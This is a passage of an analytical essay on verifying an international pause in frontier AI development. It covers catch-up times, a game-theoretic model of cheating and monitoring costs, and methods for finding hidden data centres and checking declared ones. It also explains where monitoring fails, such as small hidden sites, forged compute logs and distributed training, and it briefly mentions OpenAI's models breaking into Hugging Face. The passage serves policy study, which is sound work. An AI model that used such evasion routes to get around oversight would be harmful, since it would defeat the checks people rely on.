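Washington also now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, under a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the chip controls and the crackdown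 on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

Which measure would give a paused leader more time depends on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. As a rule of thumb from his simpler formula, cutting own research by 10% adds about a tenth of the raw lead, while cutting diffusion by 10% adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. For a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, each adds 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is eight months instead, the cut in own research still adds 0.6 months but the cut in diffusion adds only 0.2, so chip controls, which slow the follower's own research, become the stronger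 tool.

### Who could inherit the lead

If the United States stops alone, China is the obvious country to take the lead. One Chinese company's decision to stop would not change much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If the leading Chinese laboratory joined a pause, another might continue, although it would probably have less compute than the country's total suggests.

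If only one company stops, an American competitor would probably take the lead. It already has compute on the same scale, so it would catch up in about as many months as it is behind, or fewer. Gan's formula for a rival with equal compute and no copying gives less than two months for a company that is two months behind. Such a company could take the lead long before China did, which is why Anthropic expected that stopping alone would only change who leads.

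A country outside the agreement would start further back. Finke considers a country that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begins to build the data centre. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead. Open-weight models would help such a country, because it can download a model a few months behind the frontier and use its own compute to improve it. It would still need researchers and a growing supply of chips to go further than the paused members.

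The remaining candidate is a secret programme inside a country that has signed. In the leading country, such a programme could start from the frozen frontier models and be ahead as soon as it improved them. In a following country, it would have to catch up first, but it could draw on the same diffusion as the companies do. Chinese military researchers have already trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. A secret programme could also use chips from outside declared stocks. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about eight times what Horinger now holds. Most of those chips are presumably in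 ordinary commercial use, but a government would need only a small share of them to match its largest known site.

### Does overtaking a stopped leader win anything lasting?

In one breakout that Gan traces, the follower breaks out at the beginning of a 36-month pause, and the leader does nothing until the pause expires. The follower catches up at month 12 and then has the strongest models in the world for about two years. But the leader is still the first to reach Gan's final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

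The follower loses because it slows down once it is in front. It has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan's equations imply that it has covered about a fifth of the distance to the final milestone when the leader restarts. The leader's compute has kept growing, and its research capacity is eight times what it was when it stopped. It retakes the lead in about two months and finishes less than two months later.

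A stronger follower would keep the lead it had gained. One that had stayed six months behind through its own research would reach the final milestone at month 24, while the leader was still paused, and one with the leader's compute would reach it before month 20. Even Gan's weak follower would get there at about month 48 if nobody restarted, so a leader that paused for five years would lose to it as well. These cases extend Gan's calculation, and none of them allows for a follower investing more once it saw its chance. They suggest that a lead inherited by an American competitor would be much harder to take back than one inherited by China at its present level of compute.

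Gan's game of cheating and response nevertheless treats being overtaken as a serious loss. He says this makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. Two years with the strongest models might be enough to break into a rival's computer systems or design better weapons. A follower might also use the time to improve its chips and training methods, and would then no longer be limited to 13% of the leader's pace.

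In an essay on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. It calls compute the most important ingredient and says the main task is to avoid squandering the advantage. If AI also helps to build its own successor, a lead should compound. Anthropic sells frontier models and benefits from policies that keep it in front, so its argument needs independent support. Gan's model provides some, since research in the model is ten times as fast at the final milestone as at the start for the same compute. But the same acceleration lets a leader that restarts recover so quickly that, in his calibration, compounding favours whoever has more compute over whoever was ahead at first.

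In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) give reasons to expect less from a lead. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a country that built models beyond a frozen frontier would still need years to reorganize its companies, ministries and armed forces around them, and its rival could resume development in the meantime.

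That argument is strongest for economic power and most military power, and weaker for uses that need only a small group of people. No institution had to adapt before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a laboratory that uses its own models for research has to reorganize only itself. The two views therefore differ most over AI research, which includes both easily verified work, such as making code run faster, and open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. If AI remains poor at the open-ended work, people will continue to limit the pace of research, and a lead of a few months should stay that size.

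Recent changes in the rankings seem to favour the view that leads are temporary, but they happened while every company was still developing models. DeepSeek and Moonshot lost their high places because American companies kept releasing better models, which a paused company cannot do. Stanford's report says that American and Chinese models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and neither country gained a lasting advantage from it. Epoch's index shows no Chinese model in front at any point, so it is also doubtful that the lead changed hands between the two countries.

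## How soon must cheating be found?

A secret programme that needs a year to overtake a paused rival gives that rival at most a year to find it and respond. Negotiators of nuclear treaties worked to similar deadlines. They wanted timely warning, which means learning of a violation early enough to act on it, and many accepted that some violations would go undetected.

### Timely warning in nuclear arms control

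In 1989, while the United States was negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the Soviet Union, an American assessment cited by Gan divided verification into three steps. The government collects information, judges whether any cheating matters strategically, and makes sure it has countermeasures ready in time. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had already separated the first two steps. It called data collection "monitoring" and used "verification" only for judging what the data mean and how to respond.

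Judging significance was contentious because it meant deciding how much cheating a country could tolerate. Scowcroft (1989), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, put this choice to President George H. W. Bush. American negotiators were then asking for the ability to detect virtually any cheating. In an attached paper, the National Security Council staff suggested a looser standard, which required the United States to detect only cheating that gave the Soviet Union an important military advantage, and to do so in time for an effective military reaction. They warned that neither Congress nor Moscow should take this as permission for a little cheating.

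A given amount of cheating matters more when both sides have fewer weapons. The staff wrote that 500 hidden weapons would probably make no military difference if both sides had 10,000, but might if both had 1,000. *Verifying START*, an article from the Arms Control Association, likewise argues that because both countries would keep large forces under the treaty, only large-scale cheating would matter, and the United States could easily detect it.

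An AI pause is closer to the case with 1,000 weapons. The leader is only months ahead, and the follower in Gan's main example can close that gap by copying, using very little compute of its own, so monitors could not ignore even a programme that small.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works to explicit deadlines. It starts from the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It then estimates the conversion time, or how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The quantities and times below come from the 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition, in which the IAEA set them to roughly match the conversion times.

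| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

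The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the other parts of the bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the estimate of seven to ten days realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb.

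Cochran was more puzzled by the one-month goal. A month is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the parts before the inspectors noticed anything missing. The goal also allowed no time for a response, and a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state, or even for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. An advisory group had proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and inspections were less frequent than the goals required because the agency was short of resources and member states resisted.

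### The deadline for an AI pause

Gan counts both delays. Let D be the time from the start of the cheating to its discovery, and ℓ the time the other side then needs to restart its own development. A paused leader is still ahead when it restarts if

D + ℓ < T_catch,

where T_catch is the cheater's catch-up time. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs two to restart, the monitors have ten. Those ten months begin when the secret programme does, so any time that governments spend arguing over ambiguous evidence comes out of them too. If the pause is due to expire before the response would be ready, the leader restarts on schedule, and the remaining length of the pause takes the place of D + ℓ.

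Catch-up time serves the same purpose here as conversion time in nuclear safeguards, but it is much less certain. The IAEA can rely on the known chemistry of plutonium, whereas the 12-month estimate for China rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement. China's share of the world's compute suggests a figure closer to eight months.

The condition also applies only when the follower cheats. A leader that cheats is already ahead, so the other side's deadline for detecting it depends on how far ahead the leader must get before its advantage is decisive. In the main example, Gan simply assumes this takes 12 months.

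### How much monitoring would deter a cheater?

Monitors would have to be excellent to meet the deadline every time, but they may not need to be that good to deter a government from cheating. *SALT II*, an American paper on verifying an earlier treaty, defines verification as adequate when it makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. Gan turns this idea into a formula.

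Suppose that monitors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window, the time in which the other side can still answer, is w months. If findings come at random, the chance that none comes within the window is e^(−mw). The cheater then gets the payoff of an unanswered breakout, T. Otherwise the other side restarts and both get the payoff of an open race, R. A country that keeps its word gets C. Cheating therefore does not pay if

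e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

The second bound comes from the cost. Each country pays ηm for the monitoring, where η is the price of one finding a month, and would rather race openly than pay more than it gains from the pause. So C − ηm must be at least R, which gives

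m ≤ (C − R)/η.

A pause can hold only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both countries.

With the payoffs from Gan's example (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0), the temptation is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterring cheating requires 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because discovery leaves the cheater 1.5 worse off than keeping its word, while success leaves it only 0.7 better off. Gan sets η at 27, so the highest rate either country will accept is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

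Monitoring that only just deters might not reassure a government, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as a high probability of detection and 20% as a low one. The chance of detection here is 32%, much nearer the low figure. For a 90% chance of finding the programme within 12 months, the monitors would need 0.192 findings a month. That is six times what deterrence requires and about three and a half times the most that the countries in the example would pay for. If they paid that maximum, the chance would be 49%.

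Deterrence at a 32% chance of discovery also depends on the rival weighing the danger as the example does. The sceptic who halves every risk in the example gains as much if cheating succeeds as it loses if cheating fails, so deterring it takes a 50% chance of discovery. The sceptic also gains less from the pause and will accept at most 0.0389 findings a month. By the same two formulas, deterrence would need a window of nearly 18 months, and the pause would fail on the first day.

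### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

If both countries keep to the pause, neither builds a stronger model and the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research, and a government that later decides to cheat can use those chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research doubles every year. After two years without cheating, the follower could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. Its catch-up time would fall by only about half, because in Gan's model more chips do not speed up copying.

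| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0. At month 18 the pause is still barely worth the cost of monitoring, but by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for it. The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay them enough to do it.

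A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. Suppose the parties agree at the start that monitors must find a secret programme within a year. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12, it catches up 8.6 months later. Monitors who find the programme after ten months would meet the deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.

Nuclear safeguards do not have this problem to the same degree. The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries list the same conversion times, since plutonium does not become easier to machine over twenty years of treaty compliance. The IAEA could even relax its detection goals for a state once it had concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In an AI pause, a long record of good behaviour might lead the parties to relax inspections when the time available to catch cheating was shortest.

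### What moves the date

Some of the inputs change the result of month 18.9 a lot. The table gives the last month at which the three-year pause in Gan's example would hold if a single input were different.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
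| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 61% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Copying supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the assumed cost, the pause holds until month 31.8, when so little of it remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the agreement never starts. The cost of monitoring is also the input with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has run an inspection system for AI.

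Each month the leader needs to respond to cheating shortens the workable pause by about four months. A government that needed two months to convince its allies and restart its training runs would lose about eight. Preparing the response beforehand could therefore help as much as better inspection, and would probably cost less.

Matched safety research raises the payoff from cooperating. The follower normally does less safety research than the leader, but under this term it commits to doing as much while both comply. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year mutual pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the example, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. Inspectors would also have to check the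 safety work, and the term still helps if this raises the price of monitoring by no more than 27%.

When rivals are closer in strength, there is less time to find cheating. That time also shrinks faster as the follower adds chips, because a follower that relies less on copying gains more speed from them. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but they would at half the price.

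If China's catch-up time is about eight months, Gan's results for followers of different strengths imply that the pause would hold only until about month four.

If two countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead from the first day. Whether the pause holds then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The pause never holds if six months is enough, but it holds until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months.

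The last date also depends on how the countries would fare in an open race. A leader would probably expect to win more than half of the control, which leaves the follower with less to lose if monitors catch it. If the leader's share were 55%, the last date would fall to month 10.8, and at 60% it would fall to month 2.9. Gan's main example splits control equally even though one side starts six months ahead with far more compute, which makes the pause look easier to sustain.

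### What the model cannot show

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because both the payoffs and the price of monitoring in Gan's example are illustrative. The dates also depend on his assumptions that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself and that a government would actually restart if it discovered cheating.

In the game, every finding is true and public, but real monitors make mistakes. The IAEA usually accepts up to a 5% chance of concluding that material is missing when it is not. A false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping, and monitors who looked harder might raise more of them. The game also includes only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the risk of exposing secrets. The American staff paper of 1989 warned that near-perfect verification would open American sites to "a potentially dangerous level of intelligence collection", and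 AI companies and armed forces would have the same worry about inspectors in their data centres. Adding either false alarms or this risk to the game would bring the last date forward.

Gan also treats each review of the pause as a separate decision. Two governments that expected the agreement to fail at month 19 might start preparing at month 10. But governments that expected to keep renewing the pause would have more to lose by cheating, which could make it last longer. Even when both conditions hold, mutual distrust can produce an open race.

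The window shrinks regardless of the numbers chosen. Gan proves that if capability stays frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing, its catch-up time keeps falling towards zero. Doubling the time that AI takes to get from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The countries could offset this if monitoring became cheaper or the pause more valuable as fast as the window shrank.

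### Would limiting compute growth help?

A pause that also limited new chips would deal with the cause directly. Gan does not simulate this, but his equations suggest that if the follower's compute stopped growing, it would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it began cheating in the first month or the thirtieth. A rate of 0.0319 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating at the start, would then be enough throughout the pause.

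A partial limit on compute growth would have much of the same effect. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the window would stay at or above 6.89 months until about month 42, after the three-year pause had ended.

China may already be close to that slower rate. The window depends on the follower's compute, and Epoch AI's projection for Huawei's Horinger site amounts to compute doubling about every 11 months. One site is weak evidence about a country, but it suggests that the window may shrink more slowly than Gan estimates. Export controls on chips would further slow the growth of China's compute.

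A freeze would be expensive because companies use the same chips to serve customers. In the example, each country loses 0.2 by pausing. If a freeze increased that loss by more than about 0.24, the gain from cooperating would be too small to cover the cost of monitoring even at the start, and the agreement would fail sooner than without a freeze. A limit on growth would be less expensive and might be better.

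A freeze would also be hard to agree on, because it would preserve America's large advantage in compute for as long as the pause lasted. China could reasonably ask to add chips, but each one would shorten the time America had to respond to a breakout.

A country could also keep to a freeze while secretly improving its algorithms, which would shorten the window in the same way. And a freeze covers only the chips that monitors know about. A follower that secretly quadrupled its research compute would cut the 15 months to about ten.

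## What could monitors see of a hidden AI programme?

A country can cheat on a pause by doing undeclared work in a data centre the monitors know about or by using one they don't. Monitors therefore have to both check declared data centres and find undeclared ones, and a method that suits one task may be useless for the other. An inspector who can read every record at a declared site learns nothing about an undeclared one, while a satellite image may reveal the undeclared building but not what its chips are computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes much the same division between unauthorized AI development and unauthorized data centres.

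The division between declared and hidden sites matters because a cheater can choose where to break the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If monitors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a sensible cheater will use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught. In Gan's example, deterring a cheater requires a 32% chance of discovery within the first year, so that pause would fail however good the inspections of declared sites were.

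### Finding undeclared data centres

A government can use satellites without anyone's permission. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs rows of chillers or cooling towers to remove it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls this equipment hard to hide. Epoch AI's analysts use free, low-resolution images to follow a site from land clearing to finished roofs. According to its *Methodology*, they then count the cooling units and fans in sharper images to work out how much power the computers inside can use. Permits and chip data help them turn that into an estimate of compute.

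Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates one Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Epoch also warned that the many sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less reporting, could add up to a lot of compute.

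*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site these methods can detect at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, because smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could work through them. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Electricity records can reveal a large, constant load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines produce one too, and monitors need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

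All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. As chips improve, 10 megawatts will also power more computing. Epoch projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

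Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should mainly track chips and search for buildings as a supplement. Most data centres have little to do with AI, and AI chips come from very few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under a chip registry, owners would report their chips and where they are kept, and monitors would check these reports against manufacturers' records and log every transfer from the factory onwards. Chinese factories would also have to take part, which would require Beijing's consent. If the tracking worked, monitors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach a secret site afterwards.

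Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had identified the buildings that held about 15% of the total. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Data-centre operators could supply some of the missing records. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies operated 48%, by investment value, of a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. These companies could give the US government information about much of the world's compute, though presumably not about a secret Chinese programme.

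### Checking what declared data centres do

At a declared site, monitors have to confirm that the chips are serving customers or doing other permitted work, not training a stronger model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have rules under which developers report on their own systems, but that outside oversight is still needed.

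The simplest form of oversight is inspection. Inspectors can count the chips, check a random sample against the registry, and install cameras and exit controls to keep chips from leaving. But this shows only that the chips are there. If the operator switched the chips off, inspectors could be certain that they were not training anything. A shutdown is easy to check but very expensive for everyone who relies on the chips.

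Scher and Thiergart suggest the less drastic measure of limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that answer questions in text send out very little. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any of the company's code, and most of the equipment already exists. The limits would hamper some permitted services, such as video, and they might stop working if developers learned to train with less communication.

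A more exact check is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and monitors check that the jobs are genuine and that they account for nearly all the hours the chips could have run. To test the log, monitors pick entries at random, rerun that work on chips they trust, and compare the results.

Monitors can check a small random sample of the log. If a share q of the logged work is false, and repeating a false entry always exposes it, the chance that n random checks all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. When 1% of the log is false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of hitting at least one false entry, however long the log is. When 0.1% is false, the same 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and monitors would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Real checks would do somewhat worse, because researchers still lack dependable tests for forged entries and running the same program twice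 does not always give exactly the same result.

Monitors also need to know that the log is complete. Power meters and other sensors attached to the chips can roughly measure how much computing the chips have done. But at a site as large as Colossus 2, a 2% error would be enough to hide the work of more than 20,000 H100-equivalents. Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, reveal more about the kind of work being done, but engineers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to use the strongest versions.

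The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A chip with the right security features can sign a certificate that records which program it ran on which data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such features could support reports on how much compute or which training techniques a developer used, while keeping the model private. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of these features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government that had physical possession of the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

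Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with six layers, three of which are sensors, taps and chip features. They designed each layer to verify compliance without the others, so that the system would still work if one failed. The technical layers would need to protect companies' and governments' secrets, for example by letting only a verdict on compliance leave the trusted chips. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even then, the parties would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors.

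### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The remaining layers are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. All three can help both to find hidden sites and to check declared ones, since a technician who installed the chips can reveal a hidden building as easily as a false log.

Frontier models have needed hundreds of people. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each member of a secret project had a 0.5% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others, a project of 300 people would have a 78% chance of being reported within a year, and a project of 30 people would have a 14% chance. A government would vet and watch its staff, so the real chances could be much lower, but a large project would still be more likely to be reported than a small one.

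Projects may well be getting smaller. Baker and colleagues expected automation to weaken this kind of evidence, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. But people would still have to build and run the data centre.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they work best when monitors can meet staff regularly and in person, which requires the host government's cooperation. Intelligence agencies can work without that cooperation, and they have often told the IAEA about violations it had not found itself. But other countries can't easily check an agency's findings, and a government that distrusts the United States may not accept an American accusation about China.

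### Which methods are ready?

In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various verification methods would take to put in place, assuming strong political support.

| Method | What it would establish | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | What owners say they have, and where | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Declared chips are in place | Under 1 year |
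| Satellite images | Large sites exist or are going up | Under 1 year |
| Joint control of entrances and exits | Chips are not leaving | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | Where chips are and what they are doing | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to make and fit |
| Chips that prove their location by response times | Approximate location | 2–4 years |
| New AI chips with the security built in | What chips are doing | Perhaps 3–5 years |

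Repeating logged work requires a data centre that both sides trust. By one estimate, building such a centre might take years of collaboration, because neither side could assume that the other's chips were free of hidden weaknesses.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. Under these assumptions, the report judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Much of that effort would go into simple verification devices for data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. The report expects verification of AI in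 weapons to remain limited even then.

A pause that began tomorrow could therefore use chip counts, cameras and perhaps limits on connections, but monitors would have no dependable way to tell which program a chip was running. Governments would have to make up for this by inspecting more intrusively or switching off more chips than the agreement required. But they need not wait for a complete system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete one that has the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.

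The estimates also count from the start of serious work, and there is little sign that it has begun. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. These are research budgets, so they are little help in estimating the running cost that determines how long Gan's pause lasts. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the US government and industry set up test beds and build a fully verifiable data centre. Amodo, which is building verification tools, adds in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some of these tools can check only one kind of rule, so engineers need governments to say which rules matter most.

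In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. Inspections and interviews seem to belong under oversight, repeated workloads under proof, and devices in chips or data centres under infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their paper is less specific than the earlier estimates, but both countries would have to trust any device before they let it into their data centres, and joint work is probably the only way to build that trust.

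### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Most of the technical methods measure chips or chip time, but a pause is meant to stop capability from advancing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a three-year pause would need fewer than 4,000 at the end. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since much of it comes from the companies that would have stopped, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

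Normally, the companies with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms, so they tend to stay ahead. During a pause, their models stop improving, and as algorithms get better, a cheater needs fewer chips to beat them.

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by training it further or by giving it more computing time for each problem. Either can take far less compute than building the model did, so a secret programme that starts from a frozen frontier model might not need a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set strict ceilings on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Only one sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model.

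A large run can also be spread across several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors may have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips, too small for satellites to pick out reliably. But *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, argues that several methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a run secret. This is consistent with the more pessimistic findings if chips are already being tracked, as they would be under MIRI's draft agreement, because fewer untracked chips would be available.

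Agreements that limit total compute, or the share used for training, have a related weakness. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only these totals will not be enough. This would affect the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, which depends on such shares.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, the search for hidden sites fails first. Inspectors can keep watching a chip they know about however low the limit falls, but each reduction adds more buildings, and smaller ones, to the search.

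### Are training runs easier to hide than missile silos?

Anthropic's claim that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos is weakest for a large run in a new data centre. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites begin operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction starts, and outside analysts can follow the work from when the land is cleared. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is probably no easier to hide than a silo. Construction also gives monitors extra time, because Gan's deadline runs from the start of the secret research. A rival that notices the foundations could have a year's warning before then, though only about four months for the fastest builds.

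Outside monitors could not reliably detect a large training run inside a known data centre. A photograph of a silo is good evidence of a missile programme, but a photograph of a data centre shows only that someone can run a lot of chips there. The Oxford report likewise finds that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside. Inspectors with mature monitoring devices might do much better, since the operator would have to account for nearly all its chip time, but those devices are years away.

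Small programmes on existing chips are also easier to hide than silos, and one might be enough to inherit the lead for a while. The follower in Gan's main example does its own research with compute equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's. If the leader had as much compute as Colossus 2, that would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. Such a site would need about 3% of the chips that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

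But in Gan's model, a programme that small takes a year to catch up and soon loses its lead when the other side restarts. A programme that matched the leader's compute would catch up faster and be much harder to overtake, but it would need more than a million H100-equivalents, which would be very hard to hide. So for a country that is behind, the programmes that are easiest to hide are also the slowest, at least until better algorithms let a small programme do the work of a large one. The leading country doesn't face this trade-off, because even a small secret programme there would start from the frontier.

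## Why were some arms treaties closely inspected and others hardly at all?

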